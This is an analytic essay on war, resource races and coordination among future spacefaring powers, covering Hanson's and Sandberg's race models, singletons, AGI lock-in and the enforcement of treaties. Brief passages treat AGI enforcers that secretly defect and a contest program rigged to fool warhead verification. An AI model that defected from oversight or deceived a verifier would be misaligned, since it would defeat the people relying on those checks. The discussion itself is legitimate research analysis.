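*Frequent war* requires nearly all of Torres's premises and some that Torres doesn't state. Powers must want things they can't get by bargaining, or be unable to trust any bargain they make. Attacks must succeed often enough to be worth trying, and policing and deterrence must both fail. Even then, frequent wars could destroy little of the civilization. If a million powers each have a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting a war, there is a 63% chance of at least one war in any given century. But if each war destroys one power, it destroys only a millionth of the civilization,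 and survivors can resettle the ruins. Globus similarly says that war is very unlikely to consume more than a small fraction of a population spread over the whole galaxy.

*Permanently high overhead* requires much less. The powers don't have to differ, dislike each other or ever fight. Two copies of the same AI would be enough, if each wanted the stars for itself. It does require that nobody can enforce disarmament and that an undefended owner stands to lose a lot. In the contest model, ten equal powers can spend 9% of their resources on arms even when only a tenth of their output is exposed. Most of Ćirković's objections don't bear on this conclusion, because they concern motives for aggression. His claim that defenders have an overwhelming advantage does bear on it, as would any workable system of local enforcement. I think this is the conclusion that Torres's argument best supports, although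 the argument doesn't establish how high the overhead would be.

*A small chance of catastrophe* requires only that somebody could do enormous damage and that nobody could be sure of stopping them. For the whole civilization to be at risk, the weapon would also have to spread by itself, as vacuum decay would. This is close to Danaher's modest version of the argument. He doesn't find it persuasive, because the mere possibility of disaster would also count against many everyday activities, and because people who reason this way are the ones most likely to attack first. If value is proportional to resources, a 1% chance of losing the whole endowment is an expected loss of 200 million galaxies, compared with a loss of 1.8 billion from a 9% overhead.

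None of the three shows by itself that humanity should stay home. Torres reaches that conclusion with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. But humanity could also go extinct on Earth, through a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. The rule therefore favors staying only if a war in space could be worse than extinction, for example by causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Ćirković adds that if aliens exist and Torres is right about how civilizations behave, a humanity that stayed home would be an easy target.

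Waiting is much easier to defend than never leaving. Ord estimates that a 500-year delay would lose us about one ten-millionth of the reachable volume, and Deudney asks for a delay of at least a few centuries. But somebody would have to stop every state and company from leaving in the meantime. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, objects that the book doesn't deal adequately with the coercion this would take, which could become extreme.

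## Racing to claim territory first

Arriving first matters more when territory is easier to hold, because a stronger neighbor is less able to take it later. If attackers usually fail, whoever settles an empty galaxy can keep it for billions of years, and a power that arrives a year late may have lost it for good. A strong defensive advantage could therefore prevent wars but lead powers to waste resources racing for territory instead. In the basic contest model, two equal powers competing for an unclaimed prize together use up resources worth half its value. Most states spend a far smaller share of their economic output on their militaries.

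### Selection at the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson wrote the best-known analysis of such a race. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, treats stars as oases in a desert. A probe lands at one, builds a colony, and the colony launches more probes. The average number of probes that each colony delivers to the next set of oases is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources, C is the cost of a probe, and A is the number of probes that must leave for one to survive the trip.

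Suppose G is 2 at the frontier, so the number of colonies doubles with each hop. Some colonies could then launch sooner or aim farther, accept slightly less growth, and pull ahead. Their descendants would claim the next oases before slower settlers arrived. This continues until G falls to 1, when the fastest settlers can only just replace themselves. At that point, a frontier colony might launch a trillion probes and lose all but one. Selection alone produces this result if colonies differ enough in what they value, even if the founders didn't want a race.

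Colonies that fall behind inherit the same drives, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building anything that lasts. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists would leave unused any resources that can't support fast growth, perhaps including most starlight. He suggests that a wave of colonization like this may already have passed through our region. Despite the paper's title, he never estimates what share of all resources colonists would use up, and his results are compatible with a very small share.

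Hanson's model assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, that the first to land keeps it, and that technology no longer changes. It ignores differences in the resources needed for defense. Hanson thinks its most serious omission may be slower waves of settlers with other preferences, who could use what the first wave left behind. A second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would reach about half as much space. Hanson (2008) adds that how our descendants behave will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

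### How much territory extra energy buys

Selection needs many generations of settlers, but probes might cross most of the distance in a few long flights. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, studies this case. If a power makes a share f of its mass into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them, their speed as a fraction of light speed is at most

v = √(1 − f²)

Using half the mass for probes gives 87% of light speed, using a tenth gives 99.5%, and using a hundredth gives 99.995%.

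Small differences in speed can decide who gets all the territory. Suppose two powers each send the same number of equally heavy probes, and the poorer one uses a tenth of its mass to make them. If its rival has 1% more mass and uses the extra for energy, the rival's probes will arrive about 100,000 years earlier at a target a billion light years away. Sandberg concludes that when rivals start together and can see each other's plans, the richer one wins every target. This outcome transfers territory without wasting much, but it gives both sides a strong reason to spend more.

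Light speed and heat both limit how fast probes can travel. By Sandberg's estimate, a probe shaped like a 1-meter cube would heat to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed in the gas between stars. A long, thin probe could reach about 99.995% before getting that hot.

The table shows the resources a power would need for extra speed if it sent one probe to every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries the 30-gram replicator that Armstrong and Sandberg describe and brakes with their antimatter rocket. The reachable shares follow Ord's rule that ships that average half the speed get half as far.

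| Speed, as a share of light speed | Share of the cosmic endowment within reach | Mass of each probe at launch | Launch energy for all probes, as time of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.08 kg | 0.007 seconds |
| 80% | 51% | 0.2 kg | 0.3 seconds |
| 99% | 97% | 3.2 kg | 1.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 24 kg | 41 minutes |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 190 kg | 17 hours |

Increasing launch speed from 99% to 99.99% of light speed brings another 600 million galaxies within reach and takes less than a day of the Sun's output. Going even faster would add only about 6 million more. These figures assume a perfect launcher and no losses to dust, and they leave out refueling on the way. But the conclusion holds even with much worse engines. With fusion rockets for braking, launching at 99% of light speed would take about 1.1 million years of the Sun's output. The Milky Way's 250 billion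 stars could supply that much energy in about two minutes if they were all as bright as the Sun.

Refueling stops may add more territory than extra speed does. At half the speed of light, a probe that stops every billion years to accelerate again gets 86% farther than one that coasts, because cosmic expansion gradually slows a coasting probe. The greater range encloses more than six times the volume. Sandberg notes that the stops take few resources, since only one probe has to continue from each.

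### When the race could still burn galaxies

Racers can burn only the resources they already own. If they launch everything from the Milky Way, they can waste at most one galaxy out of 20 billion. Hanson's wildfire would require racers to burn much of each newly claimed galaxy to help claim the next.

Powers could burn much of what they own by competing on the number of probes they send. Once both sides' probes fly at the maximum speed, a power can improve its odds only by sending more of them, and Sandberg compares the extra probes to lottery tickets. If two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for another, with decisiveness (m) set to 1, each would burn half of what it owns. If powers burned half of every galaxy to win the next, the race would consume about half the cosmic endowment.

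They would have to burn it quickly, though. A civilization that put all its galaxy's starlight into launches for a million years would use only 0.01% of the light that Sun-like stars emit in 10 billion years. Burning half of everything in time would require a fast way to turn matter into energy. Sandberg assumes that advanced civilizations have one, but nobody knows how to build it. Civilizations would also have less reason to burn resources as unclaimed galaxies ran out, and none once every galaxy was claimed.

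Sandberg's report therefore doesn't support the view that settling space must waste much of it. But he warns that conflict, or pressure to use resources early, could reduce the eventual value of those resources by a factor of 10³⁰. That figure comes from his theory that a patient civilization should wait for the universe to cool before it computes. *Where are the aliens?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with Sandberg, now begins with a note that a later paper strongly disputes the theory and argues that it gets the physics of computation wrong. The factor is therefore too doubtful to use in estimating how much a race would waste.

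### Rivals who like racing

Most powers racing to claim territory would rather not burn resources to expand faster. A power that wants to create happy lives, or even paperclips, can make fewer of them with every galaxy it burns, so it would welcome a deal to slow down. Without a deal, it could race as hard as its rivals and start making lives or paperclips once there was nothing left to claim. Instructions to do this would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. A race among such powers can waste resources, but it gives little advantage to those with worse values.

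Power-maximizers, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls locusts, are harder to bargain with. One might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next slightly sooner, and count the burning as a success. It gains nothing from a deal to slow down, or from a deal to disarm if it also enjoys building weapons.

A power that burns resources to expand faster might still agree to slow down in return for a larger guaranteed share, if it values control of territory more than the race itself. Only a power that values the burning for its own sake has no reason to accept. The advantage from burning also depends on physics. If a day of sunlight is enough to get close to the maximum speed, more careful powers can keep up while using almost none of their resources. They would fall behind only if burning a large part of each galaxy gave an advantage in the race.

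In an online discussion of power-maximizers, one commenter put the chance that defense has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%. The commenter's reasoning was that an owner can protect distant resources with a small fraction of them, since attackers would have to send so much so far. On this view, letting power-maximizers compete freely might lose about 20% of the future's value on average. The calculation has the form

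expected loss = 0.8 × (loss if defense wins) + 0.2 × (loss if attack wins)

It gives 20% if nothing is lost when defense wins and everything is lost when attack wins. Both assumptions are doubtful, because defense takes resources even when it works, and an attacker's advantage might not ruin every galaxy. More importantly, a defensive advantage also protects whatever territory the power-maximizers claim first. The table shows results for other values, all invented, and counts territory held by power-maximizers as worthless.

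| Assumptions | Loss if defense wins | Loss if attack wins | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overhead; attack ruins everything | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| 5% overhead; attack ruins 60% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| The same, but power-maximizers first claim a tenth of the territory | 14.5% | 60% | 24% |
| The same, but they first claim half | 52.5% | 60% | 54% |

In the last case, most of the expected loss comes from the outcome in which defense wins. The 80% estimate is a guess about combat and is little guide to who will own the territory when the race ends. Another comment in the discussion calls the race a separate danger because it could favor those who launch without stopping to think about what they want. The commenter thought this might destroy about as much value as the power-maximizers would.

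### The race to leave Earth

Waiting a year to leave Earth puts almost nothing out of reach. But if two powers both launch at maximum speed, a year's lead could decide which one owns most of the cosmic endowment.

A head start matters less while probes are still improving. If one power launches at 99% of light speed and its rival waits a century, the rival can still be first to reach a target a billion light years away by using about a thousandth of a percent more energy on each probe. Sandberg therefore thinks rational rivals might all wait until their technology is mature. The richer side would then win, so the poorer one has a reason to launch early and in secret.

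Sandberg also describes how a slower power could win. Two groups race to a target 200 light years away. The richer one goes straight there at 83% of light speed and arrives after 240 years. The other can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct trip would take 361 years. But if it first settles nearby stars and pools their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. The example leaves out the time it takes to build an industry at each new star, which Sandberg elsewhere puts at about 40 years. Even light takes 200 years to make the trip, so a 40-year delay would lose this race, though it would hardly matter in a race across millions of light years.

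The first large lead might come from AI and industry inside the solar system. If self-copying machines doubled their output every year, a power with a three-year head start would have eight times as much industry as its rival. If output doubled every month, a one-year head start would give it about 4,000 times as much. The rival could catch up after the leader ran out of material or sunlight, unless the leader used its advantage to prevent this. Factories on Earth could grow quickly too, but a Dyson swarm that captured just a thousandth of the Sun's light would collect about 2 million times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth.

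Some powers might not enter the race. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that AI systems built to defend a country or company may never settle space, because the humans in charge don't support it or it lies outside the organization's mandate. A less constrained rival could then build up an overwhelming energy supply. One reply to the post suggests that a defender on Earth could wreck the rival's first large structures with a much cheaper projectile. If so, Earth would have the advantage early on but lose it as the rival's energy supply grows.

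That creates a strong temptation to attack early. Suppose a rival has a 40% chance of winning a war against the leader now, but will have only a 5% chance once the leader's swarm is running. By Powell's condition for preventive war, two very patient powers would fight unless war permanently destroyed more than about 26% of everything at stake. If they care mainly about the cosmic endowment, even a terrible war on Earth would destroy far less than that, because the delay to settlement would be tiny on a cosmic scale. War would be destructive enough to deter them only if it carried a large chance of leaving nobody to settle space.

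Leaders who care mainly about the people alive today would judge the same war very differently, as would those who think value levels off as resources grow, because a small guaranteed share of the galaxies might give this second group nearly everything they want. The rival could instead try sabotage, which might delay the front-runner without killing many people, although the front-runner might respond with a full-scale war.

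Nuclear weapons could deter an attack on the leader, but the leader's industry might make its rivals' nuclear weapons a weaker deterrent. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that a nuclear first strike becomes feasible if AI makes large space infrastructure much cheaper and speeds up military research. Satellites could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, better-guided weapons could destroy them with fewer deaths, and defenses in orbit could stop the surviving missiles. These technologies are known, but deploying them at the necessary scale is now too expensive or too slow. A country that could build the first part of a Dyson swarm could probably afford them, and its rivals might have to decide whether to attack before they knew what it was building.

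## A single authority or an agreed division as remedies

Rivals arm and race because nobody can enforce agreements between them. One remedy is to put everyone under a single authority, so that there are no rivals. Another is to keep many powers but make their agreements enforceable, starting with one that divides space among them. The case for each is theoretical, and no authority has ever ruled even the whole Earth.

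### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to stop any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and must control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

A world dictatorship would qualify as a singleton, but so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent AI that nobody could resist. A singleton doesn't need an organization. If every advanced culture came to hold the same values, Bostrom would count them as one agency. A moral code that required its followers to favor one another could also become a singleton, because once enough people followed it and could spot cheats, everyone else would gain by joining. A singleton can contain people with very different goals, as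 a liberal democracy does. One run by an AI might enforce so few conditions, such as security, that people would barely notice it in daily life.

A government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent colonies or aliens are within reach, but the universe can hold many singletons if they are too far apart to affect one another.

In the contest model, a singleton spends nothing on arms, because N − 1 is zero when there is only one power. A singleton could also stop the race for territory. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, from Hear This Idea, the researcher Guive Assadi suggests that a world government could allot space to settlers and take it back from those who didn't pay their taxes. Settlers would then gain nothing by sacrificing everything else for speed. Assadi adds that the government would have to be able to police space,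 and he doesn't claim to know how it could.

A single authority still has to keep its own parts from rebelling and defend itself against civilizations that started elsewhere. When it meets one of those, it becomes one power among several and has to arm like the others, though if its territory is large and peaceful inside, this takes only a small share of its resources.

### Keeping one set of rules across light years

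Torres says no one can police distant stars, but enforcers sent out with the settlers wouldn't have to wait for orders. They could belong to one singleton even if they rarely communicated, as long as they all worked toward the same ends.

The most detailed case that this could last is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI is AI that can do almost all the work humans do. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, summarizes how a dominant power could use it to make a constitution permanent:

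1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give it the means, for example by building all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check on the working versions, which change as they learn.

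MacAskill compares reloading the original to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

Preserving the original is the easy part. If it takes up 10 trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year, a single copy would pick up 10 million errors a year. If the enforcers kept three copies and corrected them every year by majority vote, about 30 bits a year would still end up wrong. With nine copies, the chance of even one wrong bit in 10 billion years would be about one in 80,000. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, and the copies would give no protection against a saboteur who changed all nine.

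Applying the rules is harder, because the original knows nothing about what has happened since it was stored. To judge whether a new kind of mind deserved protection, it would first have to learn about that mind, and what it learned could change its judgment. Two settlements could load the same original, teach it different histories and get different rulings. Identical enforcers would also share the same weaknesses, so a virus or an argument that subverted one could subvert the rest.

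Unlike ordinary police, an enforcer that arrives with the first settlers doesn't have to defeat an armed rebellion if it can stop anyone from building weapons. The worst danger is then that the enforcers themselves secretly defect.

Suppose a single authority governs the 20 billion galaxies of the cosmic endowment, and its enforcers in each galaxy have a one-in-a-trillion chance of defecting in any million years. About 20 galaxies would defect within a billion years. Their neighbors would not find out for millions of years, and if defense has the advantage between galaxies, the authority might never retake them. But if the defectors stayed at home, it would lose only those 20 galaxies. Guarding against defection with 1% of output everywhere would take 10 million times as many resources as those galaxies hold. The authority might therefore do best to accept a few defections, unless defectors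 could spread, build a weapon that destroys everything, or create suffering on an astronomical scale.

### Tyranny, error and stagnation

The main danger, Bostrom writes, is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." A bad singleton would have no neighbors. When an ordinary state fails, its neighbors may overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants. Their inventions also reach it, and their example gives its people hope.

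A single authority might not have any discontented subjects either. Forethought points out that a dictator who could design new people would design them to support the regime, and would then not need to watch them. In MacAskill's example, a Stalin with this technology fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill also thinks people who seize such power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that some might torture their enemies for entertainment.

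In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against expecting a dictator with superintelligent advisers to work out what is truly good and then do it, a view they found surprisingly common among readers of their drafts. Politicians today choose advisers who already share their outlook, and a dictator could do the same with AI. He might also learn what was right and not care. If there is no objective moral truth to discover, people who start with different values have little reason to end up agreeing, however long they reflect.

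A singleton could also make a mistake permanent, even without a tyrant. *AGI and Lock-in* defines *lock-in* as a point after which far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. Lock-in can happen gradually. In Forethought's example, leaders who are sure of ten years in power use them to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty. Even a well-meaning generation could lock in its errors by designing its successors to agree with it, which would end any moral progress that comes from the young replacing the old.

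Technical stagnation matters less once a civilization has invented everything useful, but moral stagnation still matters. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could maintain a variety of societies within it. This would help, although the singleton could still end any of these social experiments if it disliked the results.

It is uncertain how long any such arrangement could last. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of its author's case for the importance of this century, because he had treated it loosely and without an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later made a much fuller argument. A singleton that broke up early would not bring permanent tyranny or permanent peace. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that a world government could rule for a million years, dissolve into competing states, and still have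 ruled for only a tiny fraction of the future.

### How a singleton might form

Bostrom thinks that life from Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton, partly because societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, states and international bodies. Assadi replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

A single authority might form because states hand over power voluntarily or because one of them outgrows the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could raise the share of China or the United States from about 15% to 95%. Even that share might not be enough to conquer everyone else. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

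An attempt to establish a single authority by conquest might cause the war that the authority was supposed to prevent. If the attempt carried a 5% chance of extinction, it would reduce the expected value of everything that followed by 5%, as much as a permanent 5% overhead would.

### Many powers under agreement

Assadi's paper is about what could prevent an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. It fed more people from the same land, so farmers gradually displaced hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease.

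Assadi sees three things that might prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that each group can ignore its competitors. If it takes at least one of them, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier remedies are missing. Assadi gives no figures. Someone who put each probability at 50% would get a chance of at least 12.5%. The result might still be good, since the definition says only that nobody chose it.

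Through an agreement, many powers would seek both coordination and a defensive advantage. They could divide territory before settlement, limit weapons, send inspectors, and commit to act jointly against violators.

#### Dividing territory before anyone leaves

Rivals who expect a wasteful race should accept a wide range of divisions. In the fixed-prize contest model with m = 1, two equal powers each spend a quarter of the prize and have an even chance of winning it. Racing is therefore worth a quarter of the prize to each, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. With ten powers, racing is worth only 1% of the prize to each. (They have less to gain from a deal if the race takes few resources, as it might once probes get close to light speed.)

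If a defensive advantage makes the first division permanent, the method of dividing matters a great deal. As Forethought notes, letting finders keep what they reach would favor whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favor whoever was richest. A more principled rule could be based on a moral mistake. Dividing space would therefore also lock in an early decision about who owns what, but each owner could still change its mind about how to use its share.

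Powers that want different things could each get nearly everything they want. Forethought imagines one group that wants a society that is pleasant by ordinary standards and another that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies. Two powers could also share territory. If one cared about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create beings with both.

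Two powers that each want as many galaxies as possible, for incompatible purposes, can offer each other very little. Similar values can even make this worse. For example, people devoted to different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. A deal may also be harder to reach later, because people who would settle today for a comfortable life may want galaxies once they are rich.

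#### Enforcing the division

Users of a shared resource sometimes divide it and enforce the division without a government. Assadi takes an example from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey. In the 1970s they limited the number of licenses and divided the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with one another. They drew lots for their starting spots and moved over one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisher who found another boat in his spot had good reason to object, so the fishers could enforce the system themselves without outside police.

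Borders in space could work in a similar way, because the owner of a galaxy would have a strong reason to look for intruders. This kind of monitoring works less well for weapons that a power builds deep inside its own territory, or for minds that it mistreats there, because neighbors don't directly lose any resources. The powers also couldn't take turns holding galaxies, so a power that drew a poor one would be permanently worse off unless the others compensated it.

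Limits on weapons need inspectors. Assadi told Hear This Idea that it would help to have inspectors as trusted as the Red Cross, which most countries admit in wartime because they don't expect it to spy for the enemy. Machines could do some of the work, but the two sides would have to trust the software. In 2015 the Underhanded C programming contest asked entrants to write a program that seemed to check honestly whether an object was a nuclear warhead but secretly approved objects that weren't. A country could use such a program to get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept. The winner's program changed how much of the data it analyzed, so an object with very little nuclear material passed. Mathematical proofs about the software could rule out some of these tricks, but the two sides might still misunderstand what a jointly written program would do.

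Commitment devices, such as money held by a neutral party, might help with small violations. For large ones, Forethought proposes the same method as for a permanent constitution: two countries would verify that every military and police AI on both sides had the treaty as its goal. This requires far better ways of reading an AI's internal workings, and each side must be sure that the other has no hidden AIs.

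Powers that defend each other can each keep fewer arms. Suppose ten equal powers each keep arms worth 2% of one power's resources. An attacker faces arms worth 2% if its victim fights alone, but 18% if all nine other powers fight. Over interstellar distances, most of them would arrive too late. If only two neighbors could join the victim in time, the attacker would face 6%. Each neighbor would also prefer to leave the fighting to others, so the promise to respond has to be binding.

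The members could also invest in defense, for example by sharing designs for sensors and dispersed habitats. Assadi compares a strong defensive advantage to the isolation of the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life because farmers couldn't reach them. Some defenses would make attack safer, though, by protecting an aggressor from retaliation. Defense also doesn't stop a race for territory, so the members have to agree on the division first. Otherwise, a defensive advantage will protect whatever the winners of that race took.

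#### When an agreement becomes a singleton

A treaty enforced everywhere by AIs that no member could overrule would itself be close to a singleton, much like Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code. Assadi finds the line between one state and several unclear even on Earth, citing the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789.

The scope of a shared authority's powers matters more than its name. An authority that can only protect borders and ban a few weapons has fewer ways to impose bad values than one that decides how to use every galaxy. Its powers would have to be hard to extend, since a majority of members might otherwise extend them to ban things that only a minority values.

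### A break-even sum

Suppose a singleton with good values is worth 1 and one with bad values is worth nothing. If rivals waste 20% of their resources on conflict but otherwise do as much good as the good singleton would, rivalry is worth 0.8. A singleton then has the higher expected value only if it has more than an 80% chance of having good values.

More generally, the chance has to be above

(v + b) / (s + b)

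where v is the value of rivalry, s is the value of a good singleton after its policing costs, and b is how far a bad singleton falls below zero. All the inputs in the table are invented.

| Assumptions | Chance of good values the singleton needs |
|---|---|
| Rivals waste 20% | 80% |
| Rivals waste 5% | 95% |
| Rivals waste 50% | 50% |
| Rivals waste 20%; the singleton spends 5% on policing | 84% |
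| Rivals waste 20%; a bad singleton is as bad as a good one is good | 90% |
| Rivals waste 20%; only half of what remains is in good hands | 40% |
| Rivals waste 20% and spend another 2% on carrying out cruel threats, with suffering weighted ten times | 58% |

The last row matters because rivals may carry out some of their threats. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes count for much more than good ones, using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the future's value. A singleton would have nobody inside its borders strong enough to make such threats, but a cruel one could cause the same suffering itself.

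#### Rivals with mixed values

The most doubtful input is the assumption that rivals have good values. If nobody can be 80% sure that a singleton would have good values, it is odd to be certain that every rival does. Suppose instead that a singleton and each of ten equal rivals have a 30% chance of good values, with each rival's chance independent of the others'. If value is proportional to resources, the singleton is worth 0.3 on average, despite a 70% chance of losing everything. The rivals are worth only 0.24 on average, because they waste a fifth of their resources.

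The answer reverses if value levels off as resources grow. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the ten rivals has good values. By the earlier formula, with a halfway point of a million galaxies, one good power with a tenth of the resources left after the waste achieves more than 99.9% of the maximum value. Rivalry is then worth about 0.97, as long as the bad powers don't actively cause harm, while the singleton is still worth only 0.3. Under these assumptions, the choice depends much more on how value grows with resources than on how much the rivals waste.

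Trade can also make many powers better than a single ruler. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people who want ever more resources as among people in general. Most other people would gladly sell their share of the distant galaxies, so if 1% of people have the right values, they might end up with about 10% of those galaxies. A ruler picked at random would have the right values only 1% of the time. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a rough guess, and it fails if most people want galaxies for themselves.

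However, the way a singleton forms would affect who founds it. A violent struggle for power would probably favor founders with worse values than average, while a long and open constitutional process might favor founders with better ones. MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the future will on average be only 5% to 10% as valuable as it could be. That estimate covers futures with a singleton and futures with rival powers, so it doesn't favor either arrangement.

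#### Comparing a singleton with a treaty

A singleton also has to do better than the best agreement the powers could keep, which may waste much less than open rivalry. If a treaty cut the waste from 20% to 5%, including the resources used for inspections, and the members' values were as good as in the first calculation, a singleton would need a 95% chance of good values instead of 80%. If the treaty had only a 70% chance of holding, and failure brought back the full 20%, the average waste would be 9.5% and the singleton would need a 90.5% chance.
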